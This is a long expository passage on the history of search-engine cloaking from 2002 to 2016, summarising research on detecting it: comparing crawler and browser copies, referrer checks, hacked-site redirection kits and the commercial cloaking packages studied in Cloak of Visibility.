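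Scripts were a bigger obstacle, because most crawlers still ignored them. In August 2003 a site owner described a web design firm that had a page for each city it served, with text and links hidden by a script, and usually came first in searches for those cities. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* still described redirection by script as the most widespread kind of redirection and hard to detect. BMW's doorway pages would have passed every test of colour, size and position, because their text was visible in any browser that did not run the script.

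Even a perfect measurement of visibility could not have separated spam from honest uses of hidden text. Designers who wanted an unusual typeface often displayed a heading as an image and hid the same words as text for screen readers. One designer told Cutts they had done this for a heading that read "What we do", and asked whether Google had a threshold for the amount of hidden text. Cutts did not settle the question in his published replies. Quantity would be a useful clue, since three hidden words that repeat an image are very different from 60 that repeat nothing, but a spammer who knew the threshold could stay just below it. By 2008 the advice circulating among site owners was to hide only the exact words that appeared in the image.

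### A classifier that did not look at the page

A search engine could look for signs of spam in a page's words without checking whether those words were visible. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, tested this on pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004. They drew a random sample of 17,168 pages from the English part of a collection of about 105 million pages, judged each one by hand, and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam.

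For each page, they measured features such as the number of words, the length of the title, the share of very common words, and how far a compression program could shrink the page, which shows how repetitive it is. One feature was the "fraction of visible content", which was the size of the words outside the markup divided by the size of the whole file. The researchers wanted to see whether this fraction would reveal keywords that spammers put in meta tags and code comments.

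Spam was more common on pages where the fraction was high. The researchers attributed this to spammers who wrote for crawlers and did not bother with design, so their pages had less markup than normal ones. The feature therefore measured poor design more than hidden text. It also did not account for styles, so white text on a white background counted as visible.

Suppose a 10,000-byte file contains 1,000 bytes of words, a fraction of 10%, which is about the median in the study. Adding 1,000 bytes of keywords in white type raises the fraction to 2,000/11,000, or 18%, just as black text would. Putting the same keywords in a meta tag instead lowers it to 1,000/11,000, or 9%. Visitors see neither list, so hidden keywords can move the fraction in either direction.

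No feature did well alone. The best, compressibility, found 660 of the spam pages (27.9%) and misclassified 12.0% of the whole sample, while labelling every page as non-spam would have misclassified 13.8%. Ntoulas and colleagues gave no separate result for visible content.

Combining the features worked much better. The researchers trained a decision tree, which classifies pages through a series of tests on their features, and evaluated it on pages left out of the training. A single tree found 82.1% of the spam. They then trained ten trees in succession, each giving more weight to pages that earlier trees had misclassified, and combined their results. This version found 2,037 spam pages, or 86.2%, but missed 327 and wrongly flagged 199 legitimate pages.

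Those 199 were only 1.3% of the honest pages in the sample. But at the same rate, the classifier would have flagged about 660,000 honest pages in the English part of the full collection, far too many to delist without further checks. Ntoulas and colleagues suggested using the classifier as a first layer that needed little computation, followed by more computationally demanding tests. They also argued that a search engine only needed to catch enough spam to make it unprofitable.

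The classifier could flag a page stuffed with keywords whether or not the owner had hidden them, and without judging anyone's intent. But it could examine only the copy the crawler received. If a cloaker sent the crawler well-written text taken from an honest site and sent visitors something else, the classifier would have found nothing unusual.

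## Comparing the crawler's copy with the browser's copy, 2002 to 2006

A cloaker can send the crawler a harmless page, so a search engine also needs the copy that a visitor gets. According to *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Baoning Wu and Brian Davison, 2006), *Challenges in web search engines* (Henzinger, Motwani and Silverstein, 2002) suggested crawling each page twice.

Google had similar plans. In a March 2001 newsletter interview, a Google engineer promised measures to "try to spot cloaking automatically" (quoted in dave83, 2001, *Google To Combat Cloaking*). The quoted passage does not describe a method.

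Henzinger and colleagues also saw that comparing two copies could mislead, because honest pages change between visits. News sites update their headlines, and other pages print the time, rotate their banner advertisements or, like one college home page that Wu and Davison describe, show a different member of the faculty on each visit. Earlier research that they cite found that about 20% of web pages changed on every viewing, so a program that treated every difference as cloaking would flag roughly a fifth of the web.

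Suppose the boot shop shows a new special offer on each visit. The crawler's copy mentions laces and the browser's copy mentions polish. A program cannot tell from these two copies alone whether the words differ because of who asked or when. If it fetches the page again as the crawler and the offer is now insoles, the difference is more likely due to time.

### Borrowing the visitor's browser

Search engines could get the visitor's copy from visitors. Najork, in *System and method for identifying cloaked web servers*, a patent granted in June 2005, described a browser toolbar to collect it. When someone runs a search, the engine adds a web address to the code of the results page, between tags that only the toolbar recognises. The address need not be one of the results. The toolbar has the browser download that page, reduces it to a short fingerprint and sends the fingerprint back. The search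 engine requests the same page under its crawler's name and from an IP address known to belong to the crawler, makes its own fingerprint and compares the two.

Small changes to the page must not change the fingerprint much, so an ordinary checksum, which changes completely if one letter does, would be useless. Najork's software takes short sequences of neighbouring words from the page and turns each into a number. It scrambles these numbers in several different ways and picks one from each scrambled set, such as the smallest. It then groups the chosen numbers and condenses each group into a single value, called a feature. In the patent's example, a page has eight features, and two copies count as very similar if at least six match.

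If the scrambling is random, the chance that two copies have the same smallest number equals the share of all their word sequences that appear in both. A feature matches only if every number in its group matches. With an illustrative group size of six, two copies that share 98% of their sequences have a 0.98⁶, or 89%, chance of matching on each feature, so about seven of the eight features should match. If they share only half, the chance falls below 2%, and most likely no features will match.

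Under the patent's method, a test is inconclusive if only half the features match, and the engine leaves the site's status unchanged. The engine can also wait until several tests give the same result before changing the status. Once it determines that a site cloaks, it can leave the site out of results, stop crawling it, or show searchers a warning.

The toolbar's requests come from real people's computers, so a cloaker has no way to recognise them as a search engine's. But the method works only if enough people install the toolbar and let it download pages they never asked for. A spammer could presumably install it too and send back false fingerprints. Wu and Davison objected that the method might still confuse fast-changing pages with cloaked ones. The six-of-eight rule tolerates a new date or advertisement, but not a news front page that replaces most of its stories between the two downloads.

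### More than two copies

In *Cloaking and Redirection*, a workshop paper from May 2005, Wu and Davison downloaded pages repeatedly to separate the two causes of change. They randomly selected 250,000 pages from a collection built around the top results for 412 searches. They downloaded each page four times, twice with Googlebot's user agent and twice with Internet Explorer's, with a day between the first and second pair of downloads.

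Their first rule needed only three of these copies, two from the crawler and one from the browser. It counted the words that differed between the two crawler copies, then between a crawler copy and the browser copy. If the second count was larger, the rule marked the page as suspected cloaking. A news page might have counts of 30 and 28 and pass, while a page that showed 60 keywords only to the crawler might have counts of 2 and 62 and fail.

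The rule flagged 23,475 pages. After checking 300 of them by hand, the researchers estimated that only about a third were cloaked, or some 7,780 pages, which was 3% of the whole set. Requiring the second count to exceed the first by more than 40 words helped only partly: 58% of the flagged pages were cloaked, and the rule found 67% of the cloaked pages. Comparing links instead of words flagged fewer pages, and a larger share of them were cloaked.

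For a second set, they collected 257 popular searches from lists published by Google, Lycos, Ask Jeeves and AOL, and took Google's top 200 results for each. This gave 47,170 different addresses. They again downloaded four copies, and this time used all of them. With C1 and C2 for the words in the crawler's copies and B1 and B2 for those in the browser's, the rule was to flag a page if

```
|(C1 ∩ C2) − (B1 ∪ B2)| + |(B1 ∩ B2) − (C1 ∪ C2)| > 8
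```

The first term counts words that the crawler received both times and the browser never did, and the second counts the reverse. The shop's laces, polish and insoles are not counted, because none of them appears twice. The margin of eight words allows for coincidences. If a server picks one of four pictures at random, the crawler may get the same picture twice while the browser gets two others, and that picture's file name then looks like a word served only to crawlers.

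This rule flagged 4,083 pages, about 9% of the set. In a hand-checked sample, it was correct about 90% of the time and found 88% of the pages that treated crawlers differently.

### Different copies, same meaning

Most of those 4,083 pages may have been harmless. Wu and Davison therefore distinguished syntactic cloaking from semantic cloaking. Syntactic cloaking is any consistent difference between what a site sends a crawler and what it sends a browser. Semantic cloaking is a difference in meaning that is likely to distort the ranking.

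Leaving session identifiers out of the crawler's copy is a harmless difference. Many sites add a unique code to every link on a page so that the server can follow one visitor from page to page. A crawler doesn't need the code, and if it received a new one on each visit, the search engine might treat an unchanged page as changed. Omitting the code therefore helps both the site and the search engine. Omitting advertisements helps too, at least if the engine counts links as endorsements, because a paid link isn't one. Other sites sent the crawler and the browser different stylesheets, or wrote the same links in a longer form for one than for the other.

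At the other end, some servers sent only the crawler a long list of game titles and phrases such as "game cheats", or extra links that could lead to a link farm (a group of sites built to promote one another). One video shop gave browsers a plain description of a film and the crawler a sales pitch about great prices and fast shipping. This case is harder to classify because both descriptions were about the same film.

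When the researchers checked 100 of the 4,083 pages by hand, they judged 35 acceptable and 33 semantic cloaking, and could not decide about the other 32. The undecided cases included sites that sent the full page to the crawler and a login form to the visitor. If the sample is typical, between about 3% and 6% of the results for popular searches were deceptive, depending on how one counts the undecided pages. The sample also suggests that at least a third of the pages caught by a total ban on cloaking, which Alan Perkins had argued for in 2001, would have been acceptable.

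### The two-step method of 2006

A search engine using the four-copy test would have to download billions of pages four times each, and it would still need people to decide which differences mattered. Wu and Davison tried to solve both problems in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*.

The first step is a low-resource filter that compares one crawler's copy with one browser's copy. It breaks both into words, discards any that contain digits, and keeps the page as a candidate if the crawler's copy has more than three words that are missing from the browser's. The researchers admit that they chose three arbitrarily, reasoning that a spammer would hardly bother to cloak a page for fewer. The filter ignores words that appear only in the browser's copy, because the cloaked pages they had studied nearly always gave the crawler more. A site that only withholds its advertisements from the crawler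 should therefore not be flagged.

The filter looks for new words, so a cloaker who just repeated the visible page's words a hundred times in the crawler's copy would also pass.

For each candidate, the second step downloads a second crawler copy and a second browser copy, then computes 162 features. Some features describe one copy, such as the number of words, the number of links to other sites, and whether there is a form or a script. Others compare the crawler's copy with the browser's to show how the server treats each, or the browser's first copy with its second to show how much the page changes by itself.

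A support vector machine then classifies the page. It treats each page as a point in a space with 162 dimensions, one per feature. It uses examples that people have labelled to learn the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin, then classifies a new page by which side of the boundary it falls on.

The labelled examples came from the 4,083 pages of the earlier study. Wu and Davison checked one page from each site by hand. If it used semantic cloaking, they also checked and added the site's other pages. This gave them 1,285 pages, 539 of them deceptive and 746 not. In each of five random splits, they trained the classifier on 60% of the pages and tested it on the rest. On average, 93% of the pages it flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it found 85% of the deceptive pages (its recall). For a test set with about 216 deceptive pages, this means it found about 183,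 missed 33 and wrongly flagged 14 non-deceptive pages.

These figures probably overstate the method's performance a little. Several deceptive pages could come from one site, and a random split would often put some in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier may then have recognised traits of particular sites as much as cloaking in general.

The classifier also learned to spot deception in the response header, a few lines of technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers do not display. In 2005, many spammers put keywords and descriptions there, although the standard has no such fields, and they did so only when the visitor seemed to be a crawler. Nearly all the strongest signs of deception were of this type. When the researchers trained a decision tree on the same data, its first test was whether the description in the header was longer for the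 crawler. That test alone identified 139 deceptive pages without error, over 40% of the deceptive pages in the training set. Signs that a page was not deceptive included the same stylesheet and the same copyright notice in both copies.

The classifier recognised deception mostly by its side effects. None of the 162 features measured the meaning of the two copies, and a spammer could stop putting keywords in the header with little loss. Wu and Davison expected spammers to adapt and recommended retraining the classifier periodically.

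### Cloaking in a web directory

The researchers next tried the method on the Open Directory Project, a large catalogue of websites. They took 4,378,870 addresses from its 2004 edition and downloaded two copies of each page. The filter kept 364,993 candidates, or 8.3%. They then downloaded two more copies of each candidate, making about 9.5 million downloads in total. Downloading four copies of every page would have taken 17.5 million. The classifier flagged 46,806 pages.

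To find out how far they could trust that number, they checked 400 random candidates by hand and found 52 cases of semantic cloaking. On this sample the classifier had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 82.7%. Multiplying the flagged pages by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the missed pages:

```
46,806 × 0.915 / 0.827 ≈ 51,800
```

That is a little over 1% of the directory. A simpler estimate, made without the classifier, extends the sample's rate of 52 deceptive pages in 400 candidates to all 364,993, which gives about 47,400. The two results are close, but both depend on those 52 pages, and sampling error would allow anything from about 35,000 to 60,000. Neither estimate includes deceptive pages that the filter missed. Games, recreation, sports and the arts had the highest shares of flagged pages.

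### What the extra copies bought

Since the filter managed with two copies, perhaps the classifier could too. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* tested this by removing every feature that depended on the second pair of downloads, which left 66. After retraining, the smaller classifier had a higher recall on the directory sample, 90%, but its precision fell to 77%. Converted into pages, the percentages come to roughly this:

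| Copies used | Flagged | Correctly | Wrongly | Deceptive pages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 61 | 47 | 14 | 5 |
| Four | 47 | 43 | 4 | 9 |

With the second pair of copies, the method wrongly flagged ten fewer legitimate pages but missed four more deceptive ones. Across all the candidates in the directory, that would be about 9,000 fewer false positives and about 3,700 more misses.

Wu and Davison thought a search engine would prefer the four-copy version, and for automatic penalties they were surely right. A missed page wastes some searchers' time, but the engine can catch it on a later crawl. A mistaken penalty can remove an honest business from the results without its owner knowing why, and searchers lose a page they might have wanted. The choice is less clear if the classifier only lists pages for human reviewers. With the other version, they would check 61 pages instead of 47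 and find four more offenders.

### Where the money was

Fetching even two copies of every page is a lot of work, so it helps to know where cloaking is likely. Two Microsoft researchers, Chellapilla and Chickering, expected to find more of it where there was more money to be made. Their paper, *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability*, appeared in August 2006 in *Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, the proceedings of a workshop that Davison and Najork helped to organise.

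They drew up two lists of 5,000 searches each from MSN Search's logs. One had the most popular searches of a month, and the other had the searches that earned the most advertising revenue in a day. Only 826 searches were on both. They collected the top 200 results for every search from Google, MSN Search and Ask.com, which gave 1.49 million different URLs for the popular list and 1.28 million for the lucrative one.

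They also stopped early whenever they could. For 70 to 75% of the addresses, the crawler's copy and the browser's copy were identical, and for another 14% or so the code differed but the words did not. Only the remaining 12% needed a second pair of downloads. For those, they measured the difference between two copies, T1 and T2, as

```
D(T1, T2) = 1 − 2 × |T1 ∩ T2| / (|T1| + |T2|)
```

which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no words in common. Repeated words count each time they occur, so this measure would notice a cloaker who only repeated words already on the page. Dividing by the combined length keeps long pages from looking suspicious just because they have more words to change. The cloaking score then compares the two kinds of difference:

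```
S = min(D(C1, B1), D(C2, B2)) / max(D(C1, C2), D(B1, B2))
```

If 50 words of a 100-word page differ between the crawler's copy and the browser's copy, and two of those 50 also change on every visit, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 0.02, so the score is 25. A 100-word page that changes ten words on every visit, for crawlers and browsers alike, scores 0.1/0.1, or 1.

Chellapilla and Chickering labelled 2,000 pages from each list as spam or not spam to choose a cut-off for the score. The best cut-off, by the usual measures that combine precision and recall, was zero, which meant flagging every page whose crawler and browser copies differed both times, even if the page changed just as much on its own. Of the flagged pages, 98.5% were spam on the lucrative list and 73.1% on the popular list. Since the flagged pages made up 9.8% and 8.2% of the results, they estimated that 9.7%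 of the results for lucrative searches and 6.0% of those for popular ones were cloaking spam.

The 98.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the 33 clear cases in 100 that Wu and Davison had found a year earlier. The searches were different, and commercial ones may return fewer legitimate sites with unusual servers. The labels may also explain part of the gap. If a reviewer only had to decide whether a page was spam, a spam page that showed new advertisements on each visit would count as cloaking. The true rate for lucrative searches could then be well below 9.7%, though the difference between the two lists still fits the idea that cloakers targeted the more lucrative searches.

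The cloaking was also concentrated in a small number of searches. In a list of 5,000 searches, results for the 100 with the most cloaking contained, on average, ten times as much as results for the other 4,900. A search engine could find many cloaked pages with little work by starting with those 100.

### A false name from the wrong address

In all of these comparisons except Najork's, researchers imitated a crawler by changing the user agent. Wu and Davison's requests came from a university network and, for half of the first study, a home broadband line. A cloaker who checked IP addresses would have seen that a request claiming to be from Googlebot came from Lehigh University, and would have sent it the visitors' page. The two copies would then have matched, and the cloaking would have gone undetected. The researchers therefore described their totals as lower bounds.

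In 2005 they invited a search engine to join them in future crawls, which would have given them a real crawler's address. Wu spent that summer as an intern at Google, according to Lehigh University's *Web spams worst enemy*, but the 2006 paper still relied on false user agents. A search engine's own crawler would already have collected the real crawler's copy. To get the browser's copy, the search engine would have needed addresses that cloakers did not associate with it. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017) still listed cloaking by IP address first among the things that earlier detection methods could not handle.

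Comparing copies could also miss redirection by script, which BMW had used, because every downloaded copy of such a page could be identical. In their sample of 250,000 pages, Wu and Davison found about 2,400 with script commands that could send a visitor elsewhere. They read 40 of these by hand and found that a fifth always redirected the visitor and another third did so under certain conditions. The software would have had to run the scripts to see where a visitor ended up.

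## Cloaking sold as a service and used on hacked sites, 2006 to 2016

Around 2000, an optimisation firm that cloaked a page usually did so for a real business, and visitors ended up on that business's own site. By 2006 spammers were also using cloaking to send searchers to pages of drug advertisements or to sites that installed malicious software. They had to hide the destination from investigators as well as from the search engine and, if they had hacked someone else's site, from its owner too. Their servers therefore needed to recognise people who had just come from a search.

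### Visitors who came from a search page

Referrer cloaking decides what to show a visitor by checking which page they came from. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes an address on a University of Virginia website that led to three different pages. Crawlers received a page stuffed with keywords. People who clicked on it in search results got a page of advertisements with links for buying drugs. Anyone who went there directly, as an investigator might, got a false message that the page did not exist.

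Other spam pages showed direct visitors a notice that the page had already been removed for abuse, or sent them to google.com, which some spam scanners automatically treated as safe. Many others sent them to a fake spam-reporting site that asked for their name and email address. Sites that spread malicious software also used cloaking. On 13 October 2006, the top Yahoo result for "mandeville chevrolet" was a page that could install a program on a vulnerable computer, but only if the visitor had come from a search.

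The simplest version checked the Referer header on the server. An investigator could get round it by searching for the page's address with a command such as "url:" and clicking on the result. The header contained the address of the results page, which included the search terms, so some spammers began checking it for commands like "site:" and "link:", which ordinary searchers rarely use. Wang and Ma's software put a false address in the header, which fooled every server-side check they tried.

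Some spammers moved the check into a script that read the referring address from the visitor's browser. This also worked on free hosts, where spammers did not control the server. But anyone could read the script and find out what it checked for. Other spammers combined the two methods by having a script send the address to their own server, which chose the page without revealing the rule.

Wang and Ma, who worked at Microsoft, built a scanner that ran a search on Microsoft's search engine, inserted a link to the suspect page into the results and clicked it. The scanner then visited the same page directly and compared the sites where the browser ended up. Honest sites have little reason to send search visitors to a different site, so a difference was strong evidence of spam. The comparison ignored the text of the page, so a new headline or date could not cause a false alarm, but a site that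 rotated visitors among several destinations could.

In a test, the scanner flagged 53 of 736 spam pages that human reviewers had found among the top ten results for hundreds of searches. A second scan eliminated two of these and a manual check removed one more, leaving 50, or 6.8% of the spam pages. The true share was probably higher, because the scanner compared only final destinations and would have missed pages that displayed spam without redirecting anyone.

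Cloaked pages also tended to cluster at nearby IP addresses. Wang and Ma started from five suspicious addresses, scanned 19,524 pages hosted at nearby IP addresses, and found that 11,973 (61%) were cloaked.

### A kit for hacked sites

Hacking an established site gave spammers a search ranking that a new site would have had to build up. For their 2011 paper, *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin ran 218 drug-related searches daily for nine months. About a third of all the results were on hacked hosts, more than 7,000 in total, that redirected people to pharmacies.

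Hackers also targeted popular searches. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) found at least one malicious link among the top results for 36% of the searches sampled on Google and Bing. This is a share of searches, so it can't be compared directly with the drug study's share of results. If 4.4% of results were malicious and scattered at random, about 36% of ten-result pages would contain at least one.

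Wang, Savage and Voelker, in *Juice*, a 2013 conference paper, took apart the software behind one such operation. (This is David Wang of the University of California, San Diego, not Microsoft's Yi-Min Wang.) They made about 40 attempts to get a copy from the owners of hacked sites before one sent them the code. In outline, it treated each visitor like this:

```
if the domain name for the visitor's IP address contains "googlebot.com":
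    send a page about a popular search, with links to other hacked sites
else if the visitor clicked on a Google search result:
    redirect the browser to a scam
else:
    send the owner's original page
```

A separate rule gave the operator access to the site if the user agent contained a secret phrase. The kit generated the page shown to crawlers on demand, using text and images that search engines returned for what people were searching for that day.

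The third branch hid the hack from the site's owner. Owners who typed in their own address saw their site as they had left it, and would discover the hack only if they clicked through from Google's results. The researchers contacted nearly 70 owners about the hack, but only seven removed the kit.

The first branch used a check that Google had recommended. In September 2006, Search Engine Watch (2006) reported that site owners wanted a way to block unwanted crawlers without also blocking Google's and dropping out of its results. Google suggested looking up the domain name for the visitor's IP address, a procedure called reverse DNS. The earliest version of the kit that the San Diego researchers found, from August 2010, relied on the user agent, but a version from September 2010 used reverse DNS.

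The kit left out the second half of Google's test, the lookup from the name back to the address. Whoever controls an IP address can choose the name registered for it, so an investigator could have chosen one containing "googlebot.com" and received the page meant for the crawler.

### Three visits and three tests

In their earlier paper, *Cloak and Dagger* (2011), Wang and colleagues measured how often searchers encountered cloaked pages. Their crawler, Dagger, collected the top 100 results from Google, Yahoo and Bing for two groups of searches. One group, which changed constantly, combined trending searches from Google, Alexa and Twitter with longer searches that Google suggested as completions. The other was a fixed list of 230 searches for drugs. Between 1 March and 1 August 2011, Dagger processed more than 47 million results.

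The crawler visited each page three times, first posing as an Internet Explorer user who had clicked on the search result, then as Googlebot, and finally as a user who had gone to the page directly. The first two visits were enough to detect cloaking, and the third revealed whether the site also checked the referring page. In one round of measurement, about 35% of the cloaked results checked only the user agent. Most of these were not malicious, though many belonged to aggressive optimisation campaigns, so sites were still using cloaking for search optimisation. Sites that checked both the user agent and the referrer were nearly always malicious.

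Dagger then applied three tests to the visitor's and crawler's copies of each page, and counted the page as cloaked only if it failed all three.

The first check compared the text using fingerprints of short passages, much like those in Najork's toolbar patent. Dagger dropped a page if no more than 10% of the fingerprints differed, which removed nearly 90% of pages.

The second compared the visitor's copy with the search snippet, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under each result. Dagger looked for each fragment of the snippet on the page and calculated what share of the snippet's words were in fragments it could not find. The score ran from 0, when the whole snippet was on the page, to 1, when none of it was. The researchers set the cut-off to keep pages where most of the snippet was missing, which removed 56% of the remaining pages.

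A page could still fail both tests because it had changed since the search engine last visited, so the third test compared the structure of the two copies. It counted the HTML tags that appeared in only one copy, once for the page as a whole and once for each level of the document tree. Each count gave a share between 0 and 1, and Dagger flagged the page if the two shares added up to more than 0.66. Most cloaked pages scored above 1. A blog that publishes new posts every hour would pass, because it usually keeps the same arrangement of headings, menus and columns.

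The snippet is useful because the search engine makes it from the copy its real crawler received. Wu and Davison had worried that a server checking IP addresses would send their false Googlebot the visitors' page. Wang and colleagues argued that this would be too risky for a scammer, because a false Googlebot might be run by a security company or the owner of the hacked site. The scammer could send the keyword page instead, but then checking the address would be pointless. The remaining choice was a harmless page, such as the site's home page, which would still differ from the scam.

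To test the argument, the researchers fetched 20,000 cloaked pages again through Google Translate, whose requests come from Google's own addresses. More than half of the pages used reverse DNS, and Dagger had detected every one of those. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample consisted of pages already known to be cloaked and so could not include any that had escaped detection.

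### What searchers encountered

Cloaking in Google's results for trending searches peaked on 12 April 2011, when Dagger flagged 2,094 of 95,974 results, or 2.2%. The average for drug searches over the whole period was far higher, at 9.4% on Google, 7.7% on Yahoo and 4.0% on Bing. The researchers doubted that better detection explained Bing's lower rate, because they kept finding large link farms in Google's and Yahoo's results that never appeared in Bing's. This suggested that cloakers were not putting much effort into Bing.

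The researchers checked 317 of the flagged Google results by hand and found that 29 were harmless, such as sites that showed visitors a login page. If the same error rate of 9.1% applied to the drug searches, the average for Google would fall from 9.4% to about 8.5%.

The choice of searches affected the results much more than these errors did. For "viagra 50mg canada", 61% of Google's results were cloaked, while the median drug search had 7%. Until early May, searches lengthened with Google's suggested completions returned 3.5 times as many cloaked results on Google as the popular searches they came from, probably because fewer sites were competing for them. The researchers picked searches they expected cloakers to target, so neither 2.2% nor 9.4% is an estimate of how much cloaking an ordinary person would have seen.

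Drug searches also gave cloakers more time to raise their pages in the rankings. A trending search might be popular for only a day or two, and cloaked pages for such searches mostly reached the lower positions. On Google, they were 4.7 times as likely to appear in positions 91 to 100 as in the first ten. People search for the same drugs year after year, and cloaked pages for drug searches were spread evenly over the top 100.

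### How long cloaked results lasted

Dagger repeated each trending search for a week to see whether the cloaked results were still there. On Google, nearly 40% of them left the top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results. By the end of the week, about 35% of the cloaked results remained, compared with 65% of all results.

Google may have caught and penalised many of these pages, but Wang and colleagues could see only that the pages had disappeared from the results. They acknowledged that some might have dropped out because the tricks used to promote them had stopped working. Their comparison with all results does not fully account for ordinary turnover, because cloaked results for trending searches were concentrated near the bottom of the top 100, where a small drop in ranking is enough to push a page out.

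Cloaked results for drug searches were not bunched at the bottom, yet they too disappeared faster than other results, so position can't be the whole explanation. They did disappear more slowly than cloaked results for trending searches. Within two days Google had lost 30% of its cloaked results for drug searches and 45% for trending searches, while Yahoo had lost only 10% for drug searches and 25% for trending ones.

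Pages could stay cloaked after they dropped out of the search results. When Dagger crawled the pages again seven days later, over 80% were still cloaked. Cloakers had no reason to take down a page that might still attract visitors, and the owners of hacked sites usually did not know about the cloaking.

Most cloaked results kept a high ranking for at least 12 hours. The researchers thought that half a day of visitors from a popular search probably brought in more money than it cost to get the page ranked.

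### When the scam stopped paying

The operation described in *Juice* was one of the largest sources of these results. From 18 to 28 April 2011, it accounted for 58% of the active cloaked results that Dagger found for trending searches. On the busiest day, it accounted for 3,041 of 4,426. During those ten days, the number of its results for the same searches nearly tripled within 24 hours of their first appearance, from 374 to 1,089. Google took about two days to start catching up.

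The operation did this with few machines compared with email spam networks, which could include tens of thousands of hacked computers. Between April and September 2011, it used 3,822 hacked sites that appeared in Google's results. From October 2011 to June 2012, when the researchers monitored the sites directly, an average of 695 were active at any time. Turnover was low, and over half of the sites that owners or hosting companies eventually cleaned up had been under the operator's control for more than two months.

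Since 2010, Google had warned searchers with the line "This site may be hacked" under some results, but Wang (2014), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Undermining Search Result Poisoning*, observed that the label typically appeared only under the result for a site's home page. Often the home page was clean and the hacked pages were deeper in the site. People could also click through to a labeled site without any further warning, whereas Google put a full-page warning in front of sites known to spread malware.

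Cutting off the operator's income seems to have worked better. Until the summer of 2011, most redirected visitors ended up at fake antivirus programs, which claim to have found a virus and charge for removing it. The operation's results then declined sharply, at about the time of an FBI-led intervention against the fake antivirus business. From July to October, many of its pages were still in Google's results, but hardly any redirected visitors. The operator tried pirated software, paid clicks and sites that install malicious programs, but never returned to the earlier level of activity. The timing in a single case does not prove the cause, but the hacked sites and the software were still in place, while the scam that visitors were sent to had changed.

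### Cloaking software for sale

By the middle of the decade, spammers could buy cloaking software instead of writing it. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten cloaking packages through underground forums, at prices from $167 to $13,188, and described them in *Cloak of Visibility* (2016). The simplest were WordPress plugins that checked the user agent, and the most elaborate included a modified web server. All but one could also produce text for the crawler, either directly or through an add-on. The most advanced copied text from pages that already ranked well and mixed in the buyer's keywords.

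The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, listed the checks in the six most sophisticated packages:

| Check | Packages, out of six | What a detector needs to pass as a customer |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | 6 | An address that is not on the package's blocklist |
| User agent | 6 | The name of an ordinary browser |
| Referring page | 6 | A click from a search page |
| Reverse DNS | 4 | An address whose domain name does not belong to a search company |
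| Country | 4 | A connection in the right country |
| Script support | 3 | A browser that runs scripts |
| Words searched for | 2 | Search terms that match the page |
| Repeat visits | 2 | A new address for each visit |
| Order of clicks | 2 | A click on the page soon after arriving |

The check on repeat visits limits each IP address to one view of the scam in a set period, such as 24 hours. An investigator who returns within that period gets the harmless page. The check also interferes with detectors that download several copies of a page from the same IP address to see how much it changes by itself.

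The check on clicks uses a cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the visitor's browser. The first page sets a cookie that expires within minutes, and the next page shows the scam only if the cookie is still valid. A person who clicks the link right away still has a valid cookie, but a crawler normally queues the link and may request it hours later from another machine, without the cookie.

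The check on search terms was already becoming less useful, because by 2013 Google was encrypting searches by logged-in users and no longer passed their search terms to the sites they visited.

Four of the ten packages came with a blocklist of crawler addresses, and three of those lists were copies of a subscription service that cost $350 a year. The service updated its list twice a day. At the time of the study, the list had 54,166 addresses, about 40% belonging to Bing, 28% to Yahoo and 10% to Google. Subscribers could report their own visitors' addresses to a central server, so a new crawler that visited one cloaked site might soon be on every subscriber's list.

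The fourth list was much broader, with 51.7 million addresses from 122 organisations, including 30 security companies as well as hosting companies and universities. The universities accounted for 17 million addresses because the list included MIT's entire range. Blocking that many addresses loses a scammer some real customers, but few people shop for pills from data-centre addresses. The lists still had gaps. Invernizzi and colleagues visited sites that used the subscription service, but its list never included their addresses.

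### Eleven kinds of visitor

The researchers designed a detector to pass these checks. It visited each page with eleven profiles, each a combination of software, user agent and network. Three profiles identified themselves as Googlebot and used Google's network. The others posed as ordinary users of a desktop computer or an Android phone, connecting through a data centre, home or mobile network. Some of these came from a Google search page, and those that ran a full browser also clicked the largest clickable item on the page. Each profile visited three times, for 33 visits per page.

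The detector then compared what every pair of profiles had received:

- the visible words and the full HTML, reduced to fingerprints
- the images and structural tags
- the requests that the browser made while loading the page, including redirects
- screenshots, pixel by pixel
- the apparent subject of the text and of the screenshots

For images, tags and requests, the difference between two sets E1 and E2 was

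```
1 − |E1 ∩ E2| / |E1 ∪ E2|
```

If two profiles each received five images and had four in common, the sets contained six different images and the difference was 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. The detector used each profile's three visits to measure how much the page changed by itself, then divided the differences between profiles by this amount, as Chellapilla and Chickering had done with words ten years earlier.

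A classifier made up of many decision trees learned which differences indicated cloaking. Its examples were 75,079 popular websites, which the researchers assumed were honest, and 19,867 shops from an earlier cloaking study that sold counterfeit luxury goods. On examples left out of the training, it was right 95.5% of the time, wrongly flagging 0.9% of the honest sites and missing 18% of the cloaked ones.

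That is about 680 pages wrongly flagged as cloaking and 3,580 missed. The high accuracy is partly due to the mix of examples, since a program that called every page honest would have been right 79% of the time. Both error rates may be too high, because some of the labels were wrong. Some of the counterfeit shops did not cloak, and others had closed by the time the detector visited. A few of the popular websites carried advertisements that did cloak, probably without the site owners' knowledge. But the detector also missed shops that did cloak. Many of these had unreliable servers that returned errors at random, so the three visits by one profile differed from each other as much as visits by different profiles did.

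No single kind of comparison was enough to detect the cloaking. The most informative sign, a script that redirected the browser to another domain, appeared on 41.8% of the cloaked pages and 0.62% of the others, so a detector that relied on it alone would have missed more than half of the cloaked pages.

### Search results and advertisements in 2016

The researchers then ran the detector on unlabeled pages. They took 115,071 from Google's top 100 results for luxury brands and 20,506 from Google ads aimed at mobile users interested in weight loss or popular apps. The detector flagged 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the ads.

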